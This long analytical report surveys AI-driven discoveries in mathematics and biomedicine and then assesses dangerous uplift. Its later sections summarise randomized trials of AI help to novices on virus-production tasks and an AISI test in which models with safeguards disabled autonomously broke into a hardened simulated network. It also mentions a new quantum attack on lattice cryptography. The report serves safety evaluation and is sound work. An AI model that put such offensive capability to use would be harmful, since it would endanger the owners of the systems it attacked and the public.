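In May 2026, OpenAI's model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than n. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the model's counterexample innovative because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks.

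In August, OpenAI announced ten more major results, which resolved three further Erdős problems. Mowshowitz lists them in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. In one problem, every pair of people in a group is joined by a line in one of k colours. If the group is large enough, some three people must be joined by lines of a single colour. The new result is that the group size needed to guarantee this grows faster than exponentially with k. Timothy Gowers, who had praised the unit distance proof, had not necessarily expected to see this problem solved in his lifetime.

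A solution to a famous problem is more likely to be new. Many specialists had looked for an answer to this one and would probably have known if one had been published, whereas almost nobody was paying attention to the ten problems from October 2025.

### A third of the best-known problems

Binder ranked open problems by how often the titles and abstracts of mathematical papers mention them. He found that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in the six months to December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025.

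| Rank | Resolved 1975–2025 | Resolved since May 2026 | Increase in yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 | 96 times |
| 11–30 | 10 | 4 | 39 times |
| 31–100 | 39 | 23 | 57 times |
| 101–300 | 123 | 63 | 47 times |

Mentions are a rough measure of importance, since a problem can attract many papers because partial progress on it is easy. But the increase is so large, and so similar across the ranks, that a different ranking would probably not change the conclusion.

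The count also matters because, if nearly all the models' results were counterexamples, they might simply be trying many objects until one worked, which would require little combining of ideas. In August, Gowers (2026) observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that almost all the most famous AI solutions up to then were counterexamples, though he noted that models could also find difficult proofs.

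He also warned that the category is hard to define. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Formally, his theorem gives a counterexample to the claim that, for every number, some larger odd number is not such a sum. Nobody would call the theorem a counterexample, because the hard part was proving something about all large odd numbers.

Using far more results, Binder found that explicit counterexamples make up a fifth of AI solutions among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the problems that people resolved over the previous decade. Disproofs of all kinds account for about a third in both groups. The early pattern therefore seems to have been an accident of which problems were solved first.

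These counts include only successes. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) also gives the number of problems attempted, which is rarely reported, for OpenAI's largest release, on October 6. OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372. It classed 63% of these, or about 234, as full solutions, which is about 6% of the problems attempted. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14.

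A 6% success rate is far more affordable here than it would be if each attempt required a clinical trial. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If the failures cost about the same, the whole exercise cost $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution. Checking a solution can cost more than finding it. Binder's best estimates average $110 for solving a problem (nine cases) and $940 for writing a proof in Lean (49 cases). Both figures cover computer time but not experts' time.

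### Where the ideas came from

The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables, so that the value of one determines the value of the other. It applies to puzzles where either nearly all the rules can hold at once or almost none can. The conjecture is that telling these two cases apart is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. It implies that for many practical optimization problems, it is NP-hard to find even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives.

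Proofs of this kind often encode each possible value as a long string of bits, designed so that testing a few bits can expose a false one. Complexity theorists had tried encodings called the long code and the short code. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for years, wrote that the new proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction. Aaronson (2026), her husband and also a complexity theorist, published her messages in *The Mathocalypse*.

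Moshkovitz is among the people best placed to judge, but these were her impressions on the first night. She also complained that the paper mentions earlier work without explaining how to get around known impossibility results, and that many of its citations are irrelevant. Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of the October proofs had yet been understood by any human. Specialists may still find that the code derives from something familiar, but for now it is the best candidate in the record for a new mathematical object, and a Lean proof confirms that the argument works.

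Moshkovitz, a leading specialist, could not follow the paper without AI help. When she asked Astra what one part of the construction achieved, it answered by combining claims from throughout the paper. This is a small example of the skill that Greenblatt tested with tables of facts.

Other October proofs reuse known methods in surprising places. A favourite technique of Roman Sauer's replaces a manifold, a type of geometric space, with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. He used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, which Hannah Alpert extended in a second paper. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer reports that the technique and both papers appear in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He calls the solutions "deeply creative".

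This is close to what Patel asked for in 2023, because a system applied a specialist's method to problems where the specialist had not thought of using it. It is also a much better result than that of Wren's program, which ranked fish oil 1,025th when given only the name of a disease. The model started with the problem and found the technique among a vast number of published ones. We can't tell whether it recalled Sauer's papers or found them with a search tool, or whether a prompt pointed to them. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of its 372 results.

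OpenAI later released a computer-checked proof, on October 26, that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Physicists had used the theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, for decades without such a proof. The proof solves half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The computer check shows that the argument is correct, but not how much of it people had already worked out.

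### How Alpöge and Claude divided the work

The Riemann hypothesis limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. One form of it is that the number of primes up to x stays within roughly √x of a smooth estimate. Alpöge and Claude proved it by adapting an argument that Sergei Stepanov had used for a similar statement about function fields, which are number systems built from polynomials.

Stepanov's argument relies on counting roots. Suppose that a polynomial of degree D is zero at each of N points, and that each point counts as a root m times. A polynomial has at most D roots, counted this way, so

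N ≤ D/m.

The number m is called the multiplicity, and a larger m gives a tighter limit on N. One gets a high multiplicity by making the polynomial's derivatives vanish as well. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so the argument does not carry over to them directly.

Alpöge says his route began with a result that OpenAI had published. He recognized one of its arguments as Stepanov's without the multiplicity. He then found a simplified setting that combined two quite different ideas, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. To imitate multiplicity there, they used theta lifts, a standard way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested chaining about √X of them to study the primes up to X, or about a thousand for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

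From there, Claude worked largely in areas that Alpöge says he has not mastered. His timeline for the argument runs from October 6 to November 16 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

The proof therefore belongs in more than one category. Alpöge judges that it extends Stepanov's method. It also combines a great deal of existing mathematics. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and Terence Tao's first impression was similar. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) locates the difficulty in a single estimate, which is built from theta lifts and several other established tools. The rest of the proof derives the hypothesis from that estimate in a fairly well-understood way. The long chain of lifts has the strongest claim to being new, but the main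 source for that claim so far is Alpöge, who works for the company that made Claude.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that AI at the time could not have found the proof alone, because an exceptional mathematician guided it throughout. He is right that Alpöge was essential to this proof, but one successful collaboration can't show what Claude would have done with a different partner or none. Marcus also doubts that the result is technically innovative, partly because the written version was 250,000 pages long. But length is poor evidence of whether a proof is innovative, and Rubinstein was checking a shortened version a few days later.

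By his own account, Alpöge made the first connection when he noticed that a newly published argument resembled an old one and might lead to a different problem. Claude then did much of the later work, including combining facts from across number theory on a scale that Alpöge could not match. This is only one case, and Claude may have made connections that Alpöge did not record.

### Whether models can propose new axioms

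In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that proving theorems is the easier part of science for a machine. His example is Einstein's theory of general relativity. Einstein drew discovery as a cycle in which a scientist jumps from experience to axioms, deduces their consequences, and compares these with experience. Zahavy thinks language models can do the deduction but can't make the jump to axioms.

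He distinguishes three kinds of inference. A person who knows the rule that rain wets the street can deduce from rain that the street will be wet. A person can infer the rule by induction from many rainy days and wet streets. A person can also guess from a wet street that it rained, which philosophers call abduction. Abduction may also require inventing a new rule.

Zahavy argues that neither induction nor deduction could have produced general relativity. A system that learns inductively, by reducing its prediction errors, would have had almost no error in Newton's theory to learn from. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that a body's resistance to acceleration matches its weight. The only known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet. Deduction could not have produced the theory either, because it starts from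 axioms rather than producing them.

Einstein imagined a person in free fall, who would feel no gravity, and concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same. Zahavy believes that this insight required a physical sense of falling, which a model trained on text lacks. He proposes giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can intervene.

Zahavy conceded in advance that a language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the theory. Most of the 2026 results are deductions of this kind, from accepted axioms to a theorem, so they don't refute him. The Yang–Mills proof shows that a theory physicists already used makes sense, and doesn't introduce a new one. A writer on Planet Musings, a collection of science blogs, similarly thought that a difficult quantum field theory calculation by Anthropic's models was an accomplishment that surprised experts, but in a sense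 a mathematics problem that gave no fundamental new insight into physics.

The results do count against a broader version of the claim, that models can only work out what follows from ideas they are given. Mathematicians cannot tell from the axioms alone which object to construct. If Moshkovitz is right, the model started with a result to prove and invented a code that would make the proof possible, which looks a good deal like abduction. Zahavy says that his proposal is tailored to physical science, but also that the jump is necessary in every field, including mathematics. He would have to explain why inventing the code does not count as that jump.

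His claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of the jump also goes further than his evidence. He examined how one person made one discovery, and he tested no models. One of his supporting points, that models struggle to work out the rules of basic arithmetic, relies on studies from 2024. He concedes that a model could have spotted the contradiction between Newton's physics and the theory of light, so it could have found a reason to look for new axioms without being prompted by an error in its predictions.

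### Who chose the problem

None of these results measures latent composition. Leech and colleagues estimate that the average October result took between 1 and 20 million tokens, so the model could write down intermediate steps as often as it needed to. A weakness at combining facts in a single forward pass may have slowed these systems, but it did not stop them from applying Sauer's technique to remote problems or assembling half a century of number theory. The third premise is therefore false for mathematics, because written reasoning makes up for the weakness, at least often enough to produce major discoveries.

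A mathematical problem also gives a model more guidance than a scientist usually has. The problem specifies exactly what to prove, and a failed proof often shows where the gap is. A biologist has no similar guide to an undiscovered link between a drug and a disease, and testing a guess in the laboratory takes far longer than checking a proof in Lean.

People also chose nearly all the problems. OpenAI supplied the 4,000 in its October exercise, and mathematicians had decided over decades that the famous ones deserved attention. In September, Tao (2026) wrote that finding a promising problem had become "the scarce and precious resource", since AI could now solve many problems as soon as anyone heard of them. He also complained that AI companies do not disclose their failures or how they reached their solutions. Without that information, outsiders can't tell how many leads a model followed by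 itself before one worked.

There are signs that models can also choose problems. In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reported that some systems formulate a conjecture, prove it and verify the proof with minimal human help. This is a kind of noticing, because nobody supplies the statement to be proved. But a system can generate endless true statements, and Lean can't be used to identify the ones that matter. The same article described the best AI results of that time as comparable to ordinary journal papers. Almost all of the famous results that followed answered questions that people had asked.

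## AI-proposed connections tested in biomedical research

Biologists have no equivalent of Lean, the program that checks mathematical proofs. To test whether a drug slows a disease, they have to grow cells, treat them, wait and measure the result. If the drug works in cells, it still needs slower tests in animals and patients. There are also plenty of ideas to test, with hundreds of millions of possible pairs of a disease and a substance. Biomedicine is therefore a better guide than mathematics to what an AI-proposed connection is worth when every test is slow and expensive.

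### How Google's AI co-scientist works

Google's AI co-scientist, announced in 2025, consists of several agents that run on the company's Gemini model and perform different tasks. According to a feature in Nature that year, the user describes a goal in a few sentences and can attach relevant papers. The agents search the web and scientific databases and produce a report that can run to hundreds of pages. Google published a fuller account in May 2026 and began offering the system to individual researchers.

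Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes three phases:

- **Generate:** One agent proposes hypotheses based on the literature. Another groups similar ones together, which helps keep the search from narrowing to a few themes.
- **Debate:** A reviewing agent assesses each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs, partly through simulated debates.
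- **Evolve:** One agent refines and combines the hypotheses at the top of the ranking. Another draws on the debates to write the final proposal.

The ranking is based on Elo, the rating system used in chess. In its standard form, the probability that hypothesis A beats hypothesis B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are their current ratings. A hypothesis that leads by 200 points should win about 76% of the time. The winner of each comparison takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was unexpected. This makes it possible to rank thousands of hypotheses without comparing every pair.

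However, the ratings are only a Gemini model's judgments. When Si and colleagues tested automated judges of research ideas in 2024, the best one agreed with experts only slightly more often than chance. Google DeepMind reports that the co-scientist uses most of its computation to check hypotheses against published papers and data. These checks can show that an idea conflicts with a known result, but they can't confirm an untested idea.

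The design resembles Gwern's daydreaming loop, except that the co-scientist starts from a goal that a person has chosen instead of from random concepts.

### Genetic elements that steal tails

The best-known test of the system came from José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London. His group studies cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. cf-PICIs spread with the help of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a shell, called a capsid, that holds its DNA, and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. A cf-PICI builds its own capsid but has to take its tail from a phage.

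The group had found one nearly identical cf-PICI in seven species, which was puzzling because a phage's tail usually fits only a narrow range of bacteria. *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization* (He, Patkowski and colleagues, 2025) explains how this happens. Some cf-PICIs leave the cell as capsids without tails, then attach to loose tails from phages that infect other species. To test this, the researchers mixed tailless capsids from the bacterium *Klebsiella pneumoniae* with tails from *E. coli* phages altered to make no capsids. The hybrids could inject the cf-PICI's DNA into different species, depending on the tail.

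Before publishing this work, Penadés's group asked the co-scientist how cf-PICIs could spread across species. Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025) report in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that the co-scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched the group's finding that cf-PICIs use the tails of diverse phages to reach more hosts. The answer took two days. Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

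### How much of the answer was already in print

The group gave the system its research question, an introduction and a list of references, according to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025). The Nature paper on the system, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, calls this "minimal background information". But Kowatek's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?*, a repost of a New Scientist article, reports that the material included the group's own 2023 paper on cf-PICIs.

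*A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues, 2023) had already established much of what the answer required. It had also suggested two explanations for the presence of cf-PICIs in distantly related bacteria. Either the elements could infect an unusually broad range of hosts, or they were very old and had diversified along with the bacteria.

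| Fact | In print before the test? |
|---|---|
| cf-PICIs build their own capsids and need only a phage's tail | Yes, in the 2023 paper |
| cf-PICIs occur in very different bacteria | Yes, in the 2023 paper |
| The tail largely determines which bacteria a phage can infect | Yes, well known |
| Phages probably make more tails than they use | Yes, in earlier studies |
| cf-PICIs can use tails from phages of other species | No |
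| Their capsids can leave the cell without tails and pick them up outside | No |

"Everything was already published, but in different bits," Penadés said. The first and third facts in the table form a two-hop chain with the tail as the bridge entity. A cf-PICI needs a tail, and the tail determines the host, so a different tail could give it a different host. This inference is easy once someone thinks to combine the two facts.

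The group had not taken this step in 2023 because they thought a cf-PICI could use only tails from phages infecting the same cell. Kowatek suggests the system may have reached the answer because it missed this apparent restriction. If so, it had an advantage over the experts because it did not share their assumption, and it did not need to combine facts better than they did.

The part of the connection that had not already been written down was therefore real but small. In their abstract, Gottweis and colleagues credit the system with the idea that cf-PICIs use diverse tails, but they do not mention the release of tailless capsids, which is arguably the more surprising part of the biology.

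The test also measured the AI's ability to answer a question rather than choose one, because people supplied the question. Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* quotes Penadés saying that his team deliberately chose a question they had already explored and knew had an interesting answer. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing, told Horizons that she was not surprised that AI could combine existing information to create new knowledge, but she called Google's study "more of a showcase paper".

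### Whether it would have saved a decade

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) contrasts the system's two days with the "most of a decade" that Penadés's team spent, and says the insight would have saved the team years. The comparison overstates the system's advantage, because much of the team's decade went into discoveries that the system was given as background. The team would also have had to do the experiments that confirmed the answer.

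In an interview at a 2026 symposium, quoted in the thinkmicrobe blog post *Ay! Ay! Ay! A.I*, Penadés said that all five of the system's hypotheses made sense. He also said that his group had never thought of one of them and was now working on it. If all five seemed sensible to a leading expert, a group without his unpublished data could not have identified the right one by reading them. It would have had to test them, probably starting at the top of the list. The right one was first, so the ranking would have saved the group up to four unsuccessful projects. That is a large benefit, but the evidence for it is a single list.

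The researchers gave the same material to seven other AI systems, including OpenAI's deep research agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a version of Gemini 2.0. None suggested that capsids might interact with different tails. Kowatek reports that some did not give the right answer even when the researchers supplied the paper describing it.

The co-scientist also ran on Gemini 2.0 at the time, so its success probably did not come from having stored more facts. It worked for days, while the other systems took minutes. It also generated and compared many hypotheses before choosing one. This is some evidence that written reasoning and selection can make up for weak latent composition in biology as well as mathematics. But the comparison covers only one question, and newer models might answer it without such an elaborate system.

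### A liver drug that was already in the literature

Gary Peltz, who studies liver disease at Stanford University, used the co-scientist to look for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. He tested three drugs the system suggested and two he chose himself on lab-grown human liver tissue. Two of the system's three drugs helped, but neither of his did. The best was the cancer drug vorinostat, which blocked 91% of a damage response that can lead to scarring, according to a case study by Google DeepMind (2026).

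Two of the system's three picks worked and neither of the other two drugs did, which is weak evidence that the system chose better. Three drugs picked at random from the five would include both of the ones that worked 30% of the time.

The connections were not new either. Steven O'Reilly, of the biotech company Alcyomics, objected that all the proposed drugs were already well established in research as treatments for fibrosis. Google DeepMind describes one of the drugs as a "needle in the haystack" because only a handful of papers had linked it to liver fibrosis. Both accounts imply that someone had already written about the connection. The case resembles Swanson's work on magnesium and migraine in this respect.

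The system may still have been useful, because a doctor can't test every drug that a few papers mention. Peltz noted that his own choices had more published evidence behind them, so in this small test the amount of evidence was a poor guide to what worked. But PsyPost's *Google’s AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* reports that his team had also narrowed the search by asking the system to look at epigenomic mechanisms, chemical changes that affect gene activity without altering the DNA sequence. Vorinostat acts on such mechanisms. This restriction probably removed many bad candidates, as the restriction to dietary substances did in Cheng and colleagues' search for fish oil and magnesium.

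### Robin and an eye disease

FutureHouse, a nonprofit AI research lab, asked its system Robin to find treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, which damages the centre of the retina and is a common cause of vision loss in older people. A layer of cells behind the retina normally engulfs and removes waste, and Robin proposed strengthening this process, called phagocytosis, with drugs called ROCK inhibitors.

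Robin proposed drugs, people tested them on cells in a laboratory, and Robin analysed the results to choose the next experiments. *Robin* (2025) reports that ripasudil increased phagocytosis more than any other compound tested. Doctors in Japan already use ripasudil to treat glaucoma, which makes it easier to study than a new drug.

Other researchers had suggested ROCK inhibitors for wet macular degeneration, a form of the disease in which abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina. FutureHouse acknowledges this, and claims only that Robin was the first to propose them for the dry form because of their effect on phagocytosis. This novelty is narrow, because moving from one form of a disease to another is a much smaller step than connecting fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, as Swanson did, although the underlying findings were already published in both cases.

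The experiment also tested only half of the proposed connection. In the ABC model, A is ripasudil, B is phagocytosis and C is the disease. The experiment showed the link from A to B, that the drug makes these cells engulf more waste. The link from B to C, that engulfing more waste would preserve a patient's sight, still depended on the literature. A drug can have the intended effect on cells without helping patients, for instance because too little of it reaches the right tissue or because the process it improves does not drive the disease.

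Robin's data-analysis agent also relied heavily on prompts written by specialists to produce reliable results, even though Robin was supposed to automate this analysis.

### What a result in cells supports

The co-scientist's other medical results came from similar tests. Google's team asked it for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and tested candidates on cancer cells in the laboratory. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns against treating success in such tests as a broader scientific discovery. It says positive results would support only the claim that, with experts guiding the process, the system generated candidates that worked outside a living body.

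This seems the right standard for Robin and the liver drugs too. The cell experiments are better evidence than high ratings from reviewers, because a drug that did nothing to the cells would have failed however plausible it sounded. But they are early tests, and many drugs that work in cells later fail in patients.

An experiment doesn't establish that an idea is new. In 2023 Google announced that its materials system GNoME had helped researchers synthesise about 40 new materials. An analysis the next year by Robert Palgrave, of University College London, found that none was new.

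Even checking a system's written claims can take a lot of expert time. *Kosmos* (2025) describes a system that analyses data and reads the literature. Under the paper's instructions, reviewers had to try to reproduce statements based on data with their own analysis, and look for support in published papers for statements based on the literature. They judged an interpretation only on its scientific accuracy given the rest of the report, without analysing any data.

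A statement that combines findings from several sources will often be an interpretation, so the connections most relevant to this report's question may be checked least strictly. A reviewer could accept one as a reasonable reading of the report even if it depends on a wrong result. Vivek Natarajan, one of the co-scientist's leaders, warned in Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* that a "single hallucinated claim on page 10" can invalidate everything the system produces. It may take a specialist to catch such a claim.

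### When testing is the bottleneck

Google DeepMind acknowledges that AI agents don't yet help as much with testing ideas as with generating them. Many scientists already struggle to get enough time in research facilities to run their experiments, and the company expects this shortage to worsen as hypotheses become more abundant. It also says that most scientists have plenty of ideas and that the challenge is knowing which to pursue. Google DeepMind makes one of these agents, so it has little reason to play down the value of generating more ideas.

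A simple model illustrates what this means for the value of AI. Suppose that a laboratory can afford to test only one idea, and picks the one with the highest rating out of n candidates. Suppose also that the ratings and the true quality of the ideas both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of r between them. A correlation of 0 means that the ratings are worthless, and 1 means that they are perfect. The expected quality of the chosen idea, in standard deviations above the average, is then

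r × m(n),

where m(n) is the expected value of the largest of n random draws from a standard bell curve.

| Number of candidates | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 1.30 | 2.59 |
| 10,000 | 0.77 | 1.54 | 3.08 |

With 100 candidates and a correlation of 0.2 between ratings and quality, the chosen idea is on average 0.50 standard deviations better than the mean. Generating a hundred times as many candidates raises this to 0.77, while doubling the correlation raises it to 1.00. So a laboratory that can run few tests gains more from a system that ranks ideas somewhat better than from one that generates vastly more of them. These figures assume that quality follows a bell curve, which may understate the value of a wider search in fields where a few ideas are far better than the rest, though the laboratory benefits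 only if the ratings identify those ideas.

On this view, a model that found many more connections unprompted would at first mostly add to the candidates waiting for laboratory tests. It would help more if it also found reasons to believe those connections, as Swanson did for magnesium and migraine. Combining scattered facts can therefore improve the ranking of candidates. A model can do this in writing, one candidate at a time, because it is given both the drug and the disease.

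Cheaper tests would make additional ideas more valuable. The US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a national network of automated laboratories. Google DeepMind has set up a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London, and also pays independent scientists to test hypotheses that its AI agents helped produce. But automation suits only some fields, and it can't make cells grow faster.

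## Whether the limit reduces dangerous uplift

The shortage of laboratory time that slows medical research would also slow anyone trying to invent a biological weapon with AI. "Uplift" is the increase in a person's ability to cause serious harm from using an AI system. If models are bad at joining facts that nobody has joined before, they should provide less uplift, though how much less depends on whether the person needs a new connection.

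### Known methods and new ones

An AI system could help someone planning harm by finding and explaining a method that is already written down and correcting mistakes, or by discovering a harmful method that nobody has published. Helping with a known method requires little new combining of separate facts. Even if the information is scattered across textbooks, as Amodei told Patel some of it is, the person can name the goal and a search tool can collect the pieces. Discovering a new method may require a great deal of combining.

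Some developers' safety thresholds roughly follow this division. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical weapon. It also judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model falls short of the higher threshold of functionally replacing the rare expert talent whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

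These thresholds describe abilities rather than probabilities of harm, so we can't use them to calculate what share of the risk comes from known methods. But they suggest that Anthropic currently sees known methods as the more immediate danger in biology and chemistry. A model with perfect latent composition could still fail to replace a rare expert, who also knows which experiments are worth doing and why the last one failed.

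In computer security, developers already rate some models as able to discover new methods. OpenAI classes a model as "Critical" if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on such systems when given only a broad goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating at its launch in November 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says its tests support the rating for both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra.

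### Novices in a laboratory

In early 2025, AI systems began to beat experts on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3, for example, outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). It was unclear whether a beginner could use such answers to get results in a laboratory.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a randomized trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of these, 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone received objectives but no instructions for five tasks, which together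 model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence.

The main measure was the share of people who completed the three central tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by specialists and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people succeeded in one group and four in the other, so the result provides almost no information about small or moderate effects. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

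Other measures favoured the AI group. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group than in the internet group got that far. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, one of the central tasks, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably helped a little, and are unlikely to have made beginners several times more successful.

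The likely reasons have little to do with combining facts. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because much of the work requires manual skill, which is easier to learn by watching. On the task that required analysing DNA sequences, the models often gave wrong answers. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognize a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

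The trial may understate what AI can do now, since it used models from 2025 and gave participants only four hours of training in using them. It also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and did not require participants to join the tasks into a complete process.

Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* connects results of this kind to the risk of an outbreak. Its forecasters predicted that if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. Suppose that a share s of the present risk rises in proportion to novices' success, and that the rest stays the same. Then

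5s + (1 − s) = 2,

which makes s one quarter. This is a very rough reading. A trial with such a large effect would also suggest that AI was helping people with more skill, which would leave an even smaller share for novices. Nor does the remaining risk all come from new methods, because skilled people can use known ones too.

### Biology problems on a screen

The benefit looks much larger on tasks that require no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of questions and tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy, and alternated between working with AI and with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each worked in only one of the two conditions.

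Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it, with a confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four question sets with scores for experts working without AI, the novices with AI did better than the experts. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this comparison somewhat favors the novices. The participants also knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried.

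Models working alone often did better than novices using them. This suggests that part of the limit in mid-2025 came from the novices, who had to decide what to ask and which answers to believe. An agent that makes more of those decisions itself could remove some of that limit, but it could not supply the manual skill that the laboratory trial required.

Neither trial provides much evidence about latent composition, because the models could write out their reasoning, people had already set the problems, and participants could search the internet for whatever the models did not know. For known methods, then, the difficulty of combining facts inside the network gives little protection, and the laboratory work was a greater obstacle.

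### A hardened network with no planted way in

New methods of attack are easier to study in computer security than in biology, because institutes and companies publish results on them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the strongest such result so far. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong defences, which AISI spent five months building with help from a security company. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, it had no deliberately planted weakness for the models to find.

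The models received only a goal. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

How the models succeeded matters more here than their scores. According to AISI's technical report, as quoted in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and "combined what they learned across systems". AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier test networks. Nobody told the models which weaknesses to look for or which findings to combine, so the task was more like noticing a connection than answering a two-hop question is. It was still easier than noticing one without a goal,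 because the models knew what they were trying to reach and could tell when they had made progress.

Better latent composition may not explain GPT-6.2 Astra's result. Astra is also better at many other things, and it scored almost the same as Sol on BrowseComp, which tests finding facts scattered across the web. Astra also used 73.1 million tokens in its median run, which gave it ample room to write down what it had found and read it back.

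The test made the attack easier in several ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and there were no human or AI defenders. A configuration error let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike those of most companies. In an earlier outside test, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could not break into fully hardened targets. The advantages in AISI's test may explain some of the difference in results, or the targets may have differed.

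AISI did not directly measure uplift, meaning how much the models would help a human attacker. But a person who can give a model a goal and leave it to work needs very little expertise. In this field, weak latent composition evidently did not prevent models from finding a way into a defended system on their own.

### A new attack on lattice cryptography

Another example comes from the mathematics of lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the corners of the squares on graph paper but usually in hundreds of dimensions. Some newer encryption methods rely on lattice problems that are thought to be hard even for quantum computers, which could break much of the encryption now in use. Many of these methods use structured lattices, which follow extra algebraic rules that make encryption more efficient but may give attackers more to exploit.

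In November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some structured-lattice problems. It found the attack with unreleased Claude models, as Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of experts that had received the results two weeks earlier, assessed what they meant for encryption in practice. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the attack's running time, for a fixed number of lattice components of size n, as

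n^O(log n).

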